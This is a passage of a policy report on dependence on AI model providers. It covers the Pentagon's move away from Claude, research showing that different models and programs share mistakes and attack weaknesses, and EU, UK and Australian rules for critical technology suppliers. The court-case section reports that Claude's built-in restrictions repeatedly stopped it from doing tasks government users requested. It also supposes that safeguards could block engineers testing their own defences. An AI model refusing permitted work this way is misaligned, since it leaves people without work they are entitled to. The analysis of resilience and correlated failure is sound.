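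Toh and Mullins (2026) cast doubt on this in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, writing on 26 October that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped depending on Anthropic's technology. However, the reports they link to about its struggle to remove Claude date from March, six months before Michael spoke, so the reports do not contradict him. Michael's figure is also open to question, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had good reason to present the move as a success, and did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. Most of the classified work had probably moved by September, but it is not certain that the military ever finished moving the rest.

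It is also uncertain how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less satisfied with GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, and said that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The complaint was mainly about the portal, which does not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so it is not a fair comparison of the models. But it suggests that an operator can replace a model and still lose much of what people did with it.

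#### Whether a second supplier would have helped

Michael himself said that the Pentagon's being "solely reliant on one model" was a mistake, and would have been one even without the dispute. By contrast, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the order because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The company wanted to reassure its customers when it made this forecast, but its reasoning is sound.

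The Pentagon would have gained most from a second model that had already passed its security reviews and that staff had tried in their own software. The OpenAI deal shows that a second supplier is of little use on the day it is needed if that work has not begun. By the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, which at least gave the department more choice for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

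#### The court case

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one against Anthropic in the parallel case (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

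Seventeen former national security officials urged the full appeals court on 20 October to rehear the case, while the exclusion was still in force (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). They called the security grounds a pretext for punishing the company. They also pointed out that Congress gave this court sole authority over such designations, so the victory in San Francisco could not undo its ruling.

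The court's remark about refused tasks points to another kind of failure, in which a provider's own rules can make a system unavailable for one task while it works normally for everything else. A hospital or grid operator is unlikely to quarrel with its provider over weapons, but a safeguard against hacking could well block a power company's engineers when they test their own defences.

#### How far the case applies to critical functions

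The Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. According to Lauren Kahn, the model summarised information and had no connection to weapons, so removing it could not have disabled one. Officials have not published which tasks slowed down during the move away from Claude or what the move cost, so it is hard to draw lessons for a hospital or a payment system.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The Pentagon chose the deadline, and Claude kept running while its successors were tested. Even so, the Pentagon, a very large organisation with strong political reasons to hurry, needed more than six months. If Claude had disappeared from the classified networks in one evening, as Fable 5 did for the public in June, the staff who relied on it would have had at best a newly admitted alternative that few of them had used.

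## Do different AI models fail independently?

A second AI model protects an operator only from failures that the first model does not share. The Pentagon could turn to ChatGPT and Grok because the order against Claude did not apply to them. But if two models misread the same rare fault on a power line, a grid operator gains nothing from having both. How much a cap can achieve therefore depends on how often different models fail together, which is very different for losses of service than for wrong answers.

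### How shared causes change the odds

Suppose two systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. Nuclear safety engineers learned not to trust this sum for backup pumps and generators, because a flood or a bad maintenance procedure can disable several at once. They often use the beta-factor model instead, which assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures strikes both systems. If each system fails with probability Q, then

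chance that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The βQ term covers failures from shared causes, and the squared term covers coincidental failures. If β is 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.1 percent and coincidence contributes 0.0081 percent. The total is about 0.108 percent, nearly eleven times the figure for independent systems. The table gives more examples.

| β | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 0.1% of the time |
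|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

More reliable systems can still fail together. Cutting each system's failure rate tenfold makes a double failure a hundred times rarer if the systems are independent, but only about eleven times rarer if β is 0.1.

A cap may spread work between two models without giving anyone a backup. Suppose that 100 hospitals (an invented example) all use the same model, which fails on 1 percent of days. If a cap splits them evenly between two such models and nobody can switch, one half or the other loses its model on about 2 percent of days. The average hospital loses its model as often as before, but days when all 100 lose theirs become a hundred times rarer if the models fail independently, and only about nine times rarer if β is 0.1.

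Engineers can estimate β for pumps from decades of maintenance records. AI systems are too new to have comparable records, and a single β for all their failures would be misleading, because two providers may use separate servers while their models make the same mistakes. Most experiments so far have studied these shared mistakes.

### Programs that different people wrote

Software engineers argued about whether programs fail independently long before language models existed. In 1978, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Swedish State Railways used a simpler form around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement turned them red. This works only if the programs contain different mistakes, because if both make the same one, they agree and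 the signals don't turn red.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment, which used 27 versions of one program. Students at two American universities wrote the versions separately from the same description of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

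Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the least reliable gave the right output in 99 percent of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes appeared at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in close cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead people to make similar mistakes. They concluded only that extra versions may help less than the assumption of independence predicts, and they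 warned that other programs might behave differently.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that their own, more disciplined project had produced hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults. The critics had published no test of whether their programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran such a test on 20 programs, which its teams had developed much as the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent.

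This settles the narrow question fairly well. The critics may still be right that stricter methods reduce shared failures, but they had not measured the effect. For systems that must almost never fail, measurement may be impossible. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

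### The same experiment with AI programmers

Extra versions used to be expensive because each needed its own team, but AI agents now write them cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students. They used five agent products and 23 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test.

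In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Failures overlapped even when the programs came from different products. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different products failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same product. Many of the programs had calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

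A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is weaker evidence for variety than it seems, because one exceptionally bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst trio still failed 419 times, because two of its three programs shared a mistake and voting only filters out mistakes that one program makes alone.

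The programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test never failed. A buyer who had chosen two of them would have been safe, but could not have identified them from the entry test, since all 48 programs had passed it. Ron and colleagues used only one task. They also did not test outages, so their results bear on whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes, but not on whether it keeps running when the first one stops.

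### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Two language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the paper reports how often their answers matched.

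| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company matched somewhat more often than two from different companies. The difference was about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and, where known, other features such as size. This is small compared with the overall level of agreement, so on this evidence switching providers does little to change which wrong answers an operator gets. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and basic designs differed.

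The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how alike the models are. It assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but test writers usually include one that is meant to look right, and humans choose it too. The figures also don't show how often both models get the same question wrong. This could be rare even if the models always give the same wrong answer when it happens.

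Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each chose a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with everyone. But if fraud checks behave the same way, a customer whose payment one bank wrongly blocks can't count on another bank to approve it.

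### Whether better models are more alike

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, which makes their similarity hard to measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. An established measure of similarity therefore counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

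If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, their similarity score is 9 divided by 18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they succeed and fail together no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to account for whether the wrong answers match and how confident each model is in every option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, the kind most operators use.

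Both teams used multiple-choice tests, but hospitals and grid operators mostly need AI to write analysis or take actions. Goel and colleagues say researchers still lack a precise way to compare free text. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are common to all of them. The benefit of a cap could then shrink as models improve, although the total harm from wrong answers might shrink too.

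Forecasting questions avoid the problem of trap answers because they have no written answer options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly). Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and treats the three models as effectively a single source.

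That conclusion is too strong, because the error here is the forecast minus the outcome. If two careful forecasters independently give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 80 points in the same direction. Surprises therefore make even independent forecasters' errors look alike. The comparison with humans helps, but those figures come from other research and perhaps from easier questions. Stronger evidence is that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A bank that averaged their forecasts would keep that bias.

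### Weaknesses that attackers can share

An attacker who finds an input that makes one model misbehave can try it on others. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this works across a group of models. It estimates the smallest number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of the group, then divides that number by the number of models to get a score. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. For example, if an attacker wants to break 17 of 20 models, the score is 0.05 if a single attack is enough and 0.85 if each model needs its own attack.

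In the researchers' first tests, on small programs that recognise handwritten digits, groups with more varied designs and training had higher scores. When the researchers trained a varied group further on labels from a single "teacher" model, its score fell, but the usual measure, how often attacks on individual models succeed, did not show the drop. Groups of language models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model also had lower scores than the groups they came from.

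The method finds a set of attacks that works, but not necessarily the smallest one, so the models may share more weaknesses than the scores suggest. On the other hand, it assumes an attacker who can see inside the models, which is realistic for open models but less so for models that providers keep on their own servers.

### Why the models resemble one another

Providers train their models on much of the same public text. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically how shared data can make models fail together, using simple models that sort cases into two classes. Suppose three models each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular case. If each trained on its own independent data, all three misjudge it only 0.1 percent of the time. If they trained on the same data, the chance that all three fail depends on the cause of the mistakes.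 Some mistakes come from random choices made in training, and retraining with different ones can produce a model that gets the case right. Others arise because the data contain no example of that kind of case, and then every model may fail on it.

For example, suppose one grid fault in 10,000 is of a rare type. A collection of 10,000 recorded faults has a 37 percent chance of including none of that type. With 50,000 records, the chance falls below 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more independent data helps, and that each further tenfold cut in the chance of joint failure requires roughly the same amount of additional data. Language models are far more complicated than the models in this proof, but the point seems to apply to them too. If utilities don't share their records of rare faults, every provider will lack them, however many providers there are.

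Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes models even more alike. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its R1 model. An operator that used a distilled Llama as a backup for a distilled Qwen might think the two were unrelated, and a register of suppliers would not show that both were trained on R1's outputs.

Similar methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Providers mostly use the same basic design, and they adjust their models according to people's ratings of the answers. Spiro lists both as possible causes, along with shared training data, but does not try to separate them. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, may do little to make mistakes more varied.

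Some of the similarity between models' errors is unrelated to the companies that build them. The students in 1986 had no common training data in this sense, yet they made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry. Operators can also introduce shared causes of failure. If a hospital gives two models the same ambiguous instruction or incorrect patient record, both are likely to make mistakes.

### Agents that make the same choice

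Agents can cause trouble by acting alike even if none of them makes a mistake. If 50 companies' agents all book the best repair firm after a storm, most of the companies will have to wait for repairs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists a related danger, "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

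Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated such crowding in a freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Every day for 30 days, 50 agents each chose one of 20 trucking companies to carry a load. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On the first day, the same trucking company was the most common first choice whichever developer's model the agents used, with up to 76 percent of requests.

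The market then corrected much of this. Full trucks forced agents to go elsewhere, and rising prices discouraged them from coming back. The three most popular companies' share of first choices fell from 79 percent on the first day to a little over 40 percent by the end of the month, still more than twice what random choice would give. The correction was expensive for the agents' employers, because average prices nearly doubled.

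Splitting the agents among the three providers' models had no clear effect. The top three companies ended with 41 percent of first choices, against 46 percent when every agent ran on OpenAI's model, and five runs were too few to tell a modest effect from chance. Showing each company's remaining capacity cut the share to 29 percent and doubled the benefit to the customers. The models did differ in one respect, as agents that all ran on Claude were still well spread out at the end of the month, even when they could choose from all 20 companies.

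Ezaki and colleagues treat the crowding on the first day as a worst case because all 50 agents received nearly the same instructions. Real companies would write their own instructions and have their own contracts. Still, the simulation casts doubt on whether a cap on each provider's share would prevent crowding. Telling agents who is already full may be cheaper and more effective.

However, identical models do not always act alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If too many withdraw, the fund can collapse, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. Some investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and the others were language models, which reasoned from a written description.

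The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. During training, they sometimes lost everything by staying but always received a little by leaving, so they learned to leave. The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's condition was neither good nor bad, they split unpredictably between staying and leaving, although they were copies of the same model with the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that case, either everyone stays or everyone leaves, and the copies formed different expectations about which would happen.

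When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' expectations converged and they acted together. The experiment is a stylised game, but it shows that agents using the same model do not necessarily act alike. This suggests that the number of banks using the same model would be a poor guide to whether their agents will all sell at once. That would also depend on how the agents learn and what information they have.

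### What a second provider changes

These results suggest that β varies greatly between kinds of failure. The table sorts them, assuming that operators have tested the second provider's model in their own software and can switch to it.

| Failure | Effect of a second provider | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One provider withdraws a model or goes bankrupt | Removes it | The other provider's models keep running |
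| A faulty update or outage at one provider | Removes it if the other has spare capacity | The providers run separate servers |
| A government restricts access | Reduces it | The order may cover both, especially if they are in the same country |
| Attackers exploit a model's weakness | Reduces it | Some attacks work on both models |
| A model gives wrong answers | Reduces it, perhaps only a little | The models share many mistakes |
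| Agents crowd onto one choice | No clear effect | The models tend to prefer the same option |
| A cloud or network that both providers use fails | Leaves it untouched | Both become unreachable |
| The operator's own data or instructions are wrong | Leaves it untouched | Both models receive the same error |

An outage at one AI provider could cause another at a provider that lacks spare capacity. Suppose that one provider serves 60 percent of a country's users and another serves 20 percent. If the larger one fails and all its users switch to the smaller one, the smaller one has to handle four times its normal load and may fail too, even if it doesn't share the fault that caused the first outage. A cap would help by limiting how many users have to switch at once.

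How operators use a second model matters more for protecting against wrong answers than the size of each provider's share. If one bank uses model A and another uses model B, neither bank learns that its own model has made a mistake. A bank that runs both models on the same payment and sends disagreements to a person, much as the Swedish railways turned their signals red in response to disagreements, will catch mistakes that only one model makes. It pays for two models and will still miss the mistakes they share. A cap that only divides customers between providers would not create even this partial check.

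## How do financial regulators handle dependence on cloud providers?

Financial regulators in the EU and Britain set no limit on how much work banks may give to one cloud provider. Instead, they require each bank to plan for losing a supplier, and they directly supervise a small number of suppliers whose failure could hurt many firms at once. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for cloud computing, but the rules also apply when a bank buys access to an AI model over the internet.

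### What each firm must do under EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to most of the European Union's roughly 22,000 financial firms, including banks, insurers and stock exchanges.

Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and to mark the ones that support a critical or important function. The firm reports its new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and must hand over the whole register on request. It must also tell the supervisor in good time when it plans a contract for a critical function. Banks cannot see each other's registers, but supervisors can combine them to look for suppliers that many firms share.

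Article 29 requires a firm to assess concentration before it signs a contract for a critical function. The firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already has other contracts for critical functions with the same provider or a closely connected one. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a different provider. If the provider may subcontract work, the firm must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

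A firm can find that a contract would make it heavily dependent on one provider and still sign it, because Article 29 only requires the firm to weigh the risk. The check also covers one firm at a time, so 50 banks can each make a sensible choice of the same provider without breaking the rule. Because the count includes only contracts for critical functions, it could miss a firm like the one Shelby describes, which uses one provider for many minor tasks.

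Article 30 sets the minimum terms of the contract. For critical functions, the provider must warn the firm of anything that might seriously affect the service, test its own emergency plans and allow inspections. It must also agree to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

The firm also needs an exit plan for each critical service. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data and work to another provider, or in-house, without disrupting its business. DORA requires the plan to be "sufficiently tested", but Article 28 sets no time limit for the move. The article separately requires emergency measures to keep the business going if the provider fails.

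If firms followed these rules, net dependence could be low even where gross dependence was high. But each firm plans and tests alone, so many banks could plan to switch to the same smaller provider, which might not have the capacity to take them all at once.

### Why the EU declined to set a cap

DORA deliberately sets no limits on dependence. Recital 67, part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose, rejects "rigid caps or strict limitations" because they might "hinder the conduct of business" and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts. It says the law aims for a fair balance between that freedom and financial stability.

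Instead, the recital calls for a "flexible and gradual approach". Firms examine their own contracts, especially those with subcontractors outside the EU. Supervisors look for specific cases where heavy reliance on a few critical providers could strain the financial system, and stay in dialogue with those providers.

The recital doesn't estimate what a cap would cost, and its reasons may or may not apply to AI. It says that caps are not appropriate "at this stage", so lawmakers could still introduce them later. The law dates from December 2022, when presumably very few banks relied on a language model for anything important.

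### When supervisors oversee a provider directly

Three EU authorities, responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, jointly decide which technology providers are critical to finance. Under Article 31 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, they must consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are, how heavily those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

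The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the thresholds for designating a provider as critical. A provider must pass every test in the first step, starting with how widely it is used. In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it must support critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the firms, and those firms must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets.

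The provider must also serve systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the wider financial system. One globally important bank is enough. Otherwise the provider must serve three banks that are important within the EU or one country, or one such bank with an importance score above 3,000, which very roughly means that it accounts for 30 percent of its country's banking. A similar test for customers that are not banks requires at least one systemic stock exchange, clearing house or similar market operator, or three other systemic firms, such as insurers.

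The last test in the first step requires that at least 10 percent of the firms in a category either have no alternative provider with enough capacity or would find it "highly difficult" to move to one.

The authorities then review the providers that pass, without using fixed thresholds. They consider how badly losing the service would affect firms, whether the important customers depend on one another, whether critical services rely on the same subcontractors, and whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones.

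A provider that exceeds the 10 percent figures becomes a candidate for supervision, but the figures are not a cap. They also measure dependence loosely. A bank that uses a provider for one critical function counts as much as a bank that uses it for ten, and the asset test counts the bank's whole balance sheet even if losing the provider would stop only part of its business.

One exemption from EU supervision covers suppliers that work in a single EU country and serve only financial firms active in that country. A small country's domestic banks could therefore all depend on one local AI company without making it eligible for supervision.

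### An AI developer that banks reach partly through a cloud company

DORA's criteria cover firms that rely on a provider indirectly through subcontracting, and under the Commission's regulation the authorities should assess subcontractors too. Whether an AI developer meets the criteria can depend on how the authorities count its indirect customers.

In this invented example, a region has 1,000 banks with total assets of €20 trillion. Firm P, which develops the Alder models, has direct contracts for critical functions with 60 banks that hold €1.6 trillion. Seventy banks, with €2.4 trillion, use Alder for critical functions through the South cloud. Twenty banks, with €0.6 trillion, are in both groups, so the combined total is 110 banks with €3.4 trillion. A systemic clearing house also has a direct contract with Firm P.

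| Test | Threshold | Direct contracts only | Including customers of the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| Share of banks' assets | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Systemically important banks | 1 global, or an alternative | None | 1 global |
| Other systemic firms | 1 market operator, or an alternative | 1 clearing house | 1 clearing house |
| Share of banks that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
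| Result of the first step | | Fails | Passes |

Firm P passes only if the authorities count the banks that reach it through the cloud. Even then it passes narrowly, because the replacement test divides by all 1,000 banks, including the 890 that don't use Alder. A provider that serves 11 percent of banks therefore passes only if nearly all of them would have difficulty replacing it. If three of the 102 banks that would have difficulty built an easy way to switch, the share would fall to 9.9 percent. Firm P would then fail, unless other banks had no alternative with enough capacity or Firm P passed the replacement test among insurers or another kind of firm.

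This makes some sense, since a provider that customers can easily replace is less dangerous. But the authorities rely mainly on data from the firms' own registers, and a bank can misjudge how hard it would be to move. If it considers only swapping the model and overlooks the surrounding work that slowed the Pentagon down, it will report that moving is easy.

If the cloud company runs Alder on its own servers under a licence from Firm P, it might argue that it provides the whole service itself and that Firm P is not a subcontractor. The Commission's formulas don't settle whether that argument is correct.

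### The 19 providers on the EU list

On 18 November 2025 the three authorities published their first list of critical providers. They had collected the firms' registers, assessed the candidates with national supervisors and given each selected provider a chance to object, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) by ESMA, the securities markets authority. The list has 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

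DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (3 December 2026) still gives the total as 19. It reports that officials at a Paris conference the day before said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but officials set no timetable.

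A provider not on the list can apply to join, and the authorities must decide within six months. An AI developer may want to apply to reassure cautious banks, and supervisors would then not have to wait for it to pass 10 percent.

Each listed provider has a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access, but not for rejecting a recommendation. Under Article 42, national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This power can reduce dependence on a provider, but supervisors can use it only after they have found a specific risk that the provider has failed to fix, not because of the provider's size alone.

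Most of the biggest providers are American, and risk managers have doubted how much control European supervisors would have over them (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). DORA requires a foreign provider to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of joining the list, or financial firms may no longer use it. The provider may still run its services from anywhere in the world. A subsidiary gives the overseer a company in the EU to inspect and fine, but it can't keep a model running in Europe if the American parent has to switch it off.

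Better supervision of suppliers would also leave many failures unaddressed. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The rest presumably began mostly in the firms' own systems. A third is still a large share for companies over which financial supervisors previously had little authority, and a supplier's failure is more likely than one bank's own mistake to hit many firms at once.

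### Britain's regime for critical third parties

Britain leaves more to judgement. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Approach to Critical Third-Party Supplier Designation Published*. The Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are and how many firms use them, but the law sets no percentage thresholds.

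The UK process for designating a critical third party usually starts with a recommendation from a financial regulator and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The supplier has three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. The Treasury designates the whole company but also tells it which of its services are material, and stricter rules apply to those.

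A company designated as a critical third party must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It must also document how it manages those risks. Regulators can commission reviews by outside experts, much as they already do for banks, Claims Journal (2024) reported when the regulators published the rules. Banks remain responsible for their own contracts and emergency plans.

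The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for the next 18 months, because the Treasury had not designated anyone. On 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who examine financial policy, published a report on AI in finance. The MPs called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. They also wanted regulators to run stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

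The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence for possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", Computer Weekly reported.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, best known for managing investments,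 also sells Aladdin, a software platform that other financial institutions use to manage theirs.

The Treasury has done about half of what the committee asked. It has designated the largest cloud companies, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Given how long a designation usually takes, it is unlikely to add such a company by the end of 2026 unless it has already begun the process in private. The law doesn't limit the number of designations, but the government expects the total to stay small.

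### Australia puts the duty on banks and insurers

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, works through the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Australia has no list of critical technology providers like the European and British ones. APRA's standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires each firm to identify its critical operations, send APRA a register of its important suppliers every year, and manage the risks from its suppliers' own suppliers.

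CPS 230 is particularly useful for thinking about AI because it makes firms set limits for each critical operation. They must decide how long an interruption and how much data loss they can tolerate, and what minimum level of service they will maintain by other means during a disruption. The minimum service level comes close to a target for net dependence. A bank that promises to process 70 percent (an invented figure) of its normal payments without its AI system has to show how it would do so. But each firm chooses its own level, so the standard doesn't limit what the whole sector could lose at once.

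### How well the rules fit AI

#### Developers that are on neither list

Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither list, but financial rules still apply to the use of their services. A European bank that uses one of their models for a critical function must enter the contract in its register, assess the concentration risk and prepare an exit plan. However, no supervisor can inspect the developer and assess the risk to the whole sector.

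Supervising the cloud companies partly makes up for this, because they resell other developers' models, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own. The British announcement doesn't specify which of their services the regulators will oversee, so they may not include AI. Even if they do, a cloud company can't keep offering a model that its developer has had to withdraw. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, customers who used it through the large cloud companies lost access too.

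#### Versions and withdrawals

Both regimes designate companies, and DORA's registers list contracts. If a bank's contract with Firm P covers all the Alder models, its register may look the same whether the bank uses Alder 3 or Alder 4. Supervisors could combine the registers to learn how many banks depend on Firm P, but they might still not know how many would lose a service if only Alder 4 disappeared, the kind of loss that occurred in June.

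DORA's contract terms would help when a developer retires an old version for its own reasons, since the bank could insist on notice and time to move. They would have done little against the American order, which took effect immediately, because a developer can't keep a promise to continue a service for six months if its government forbids it. When a service is withdrawn this way, a bank depends on its emergency measures rather than its exit plan.

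#### Subcontractors and shared mistakes

Under the European rules, a contract must state whether the provider may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. The EU list can also include a supplier that firms use only indirectly, through several other suppliers. In practice, subcontractors are hard to identify, since most firms in the British survey did not report deep knowledge of the AI they buy.

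Banks can depend on the same AI model without a subcontractor. If several banks download an open model and run it on their own computers, a flaw in the model would affect all of them, but they may have no contract with the developer to list in their registers.

Using two unconnected providers instead of one also improves a bank's concentration assessment, so the bank could satisfy Article 29 with a model from each, even if the two models miss the same fraud.

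#### Dependence outside finance

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks and the tax authority's website. Financial regulators can now ask Amazon how it would protect the banks from another such fault, but they are not responsible for protecting the tax authority. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) notes that the EU had no general authority to oversee digital suppliers, and gives this as a reason to supervise cloud companies through financial law.

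The authorities have since extended their rules to more kinds of suppliers, but still only for financial institutions. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on those institutions' use of suppliers of non-technology services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

DORA's thresholds also count only financial customers. If an AI system ran in half of Europe's hospitals and at 5 percent of the firms in every financial category, its provider would fail the first test of reach, and the authorities would not designate the provider unless it applied.

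## What do antitrust concentration measures show, and what do they miss?

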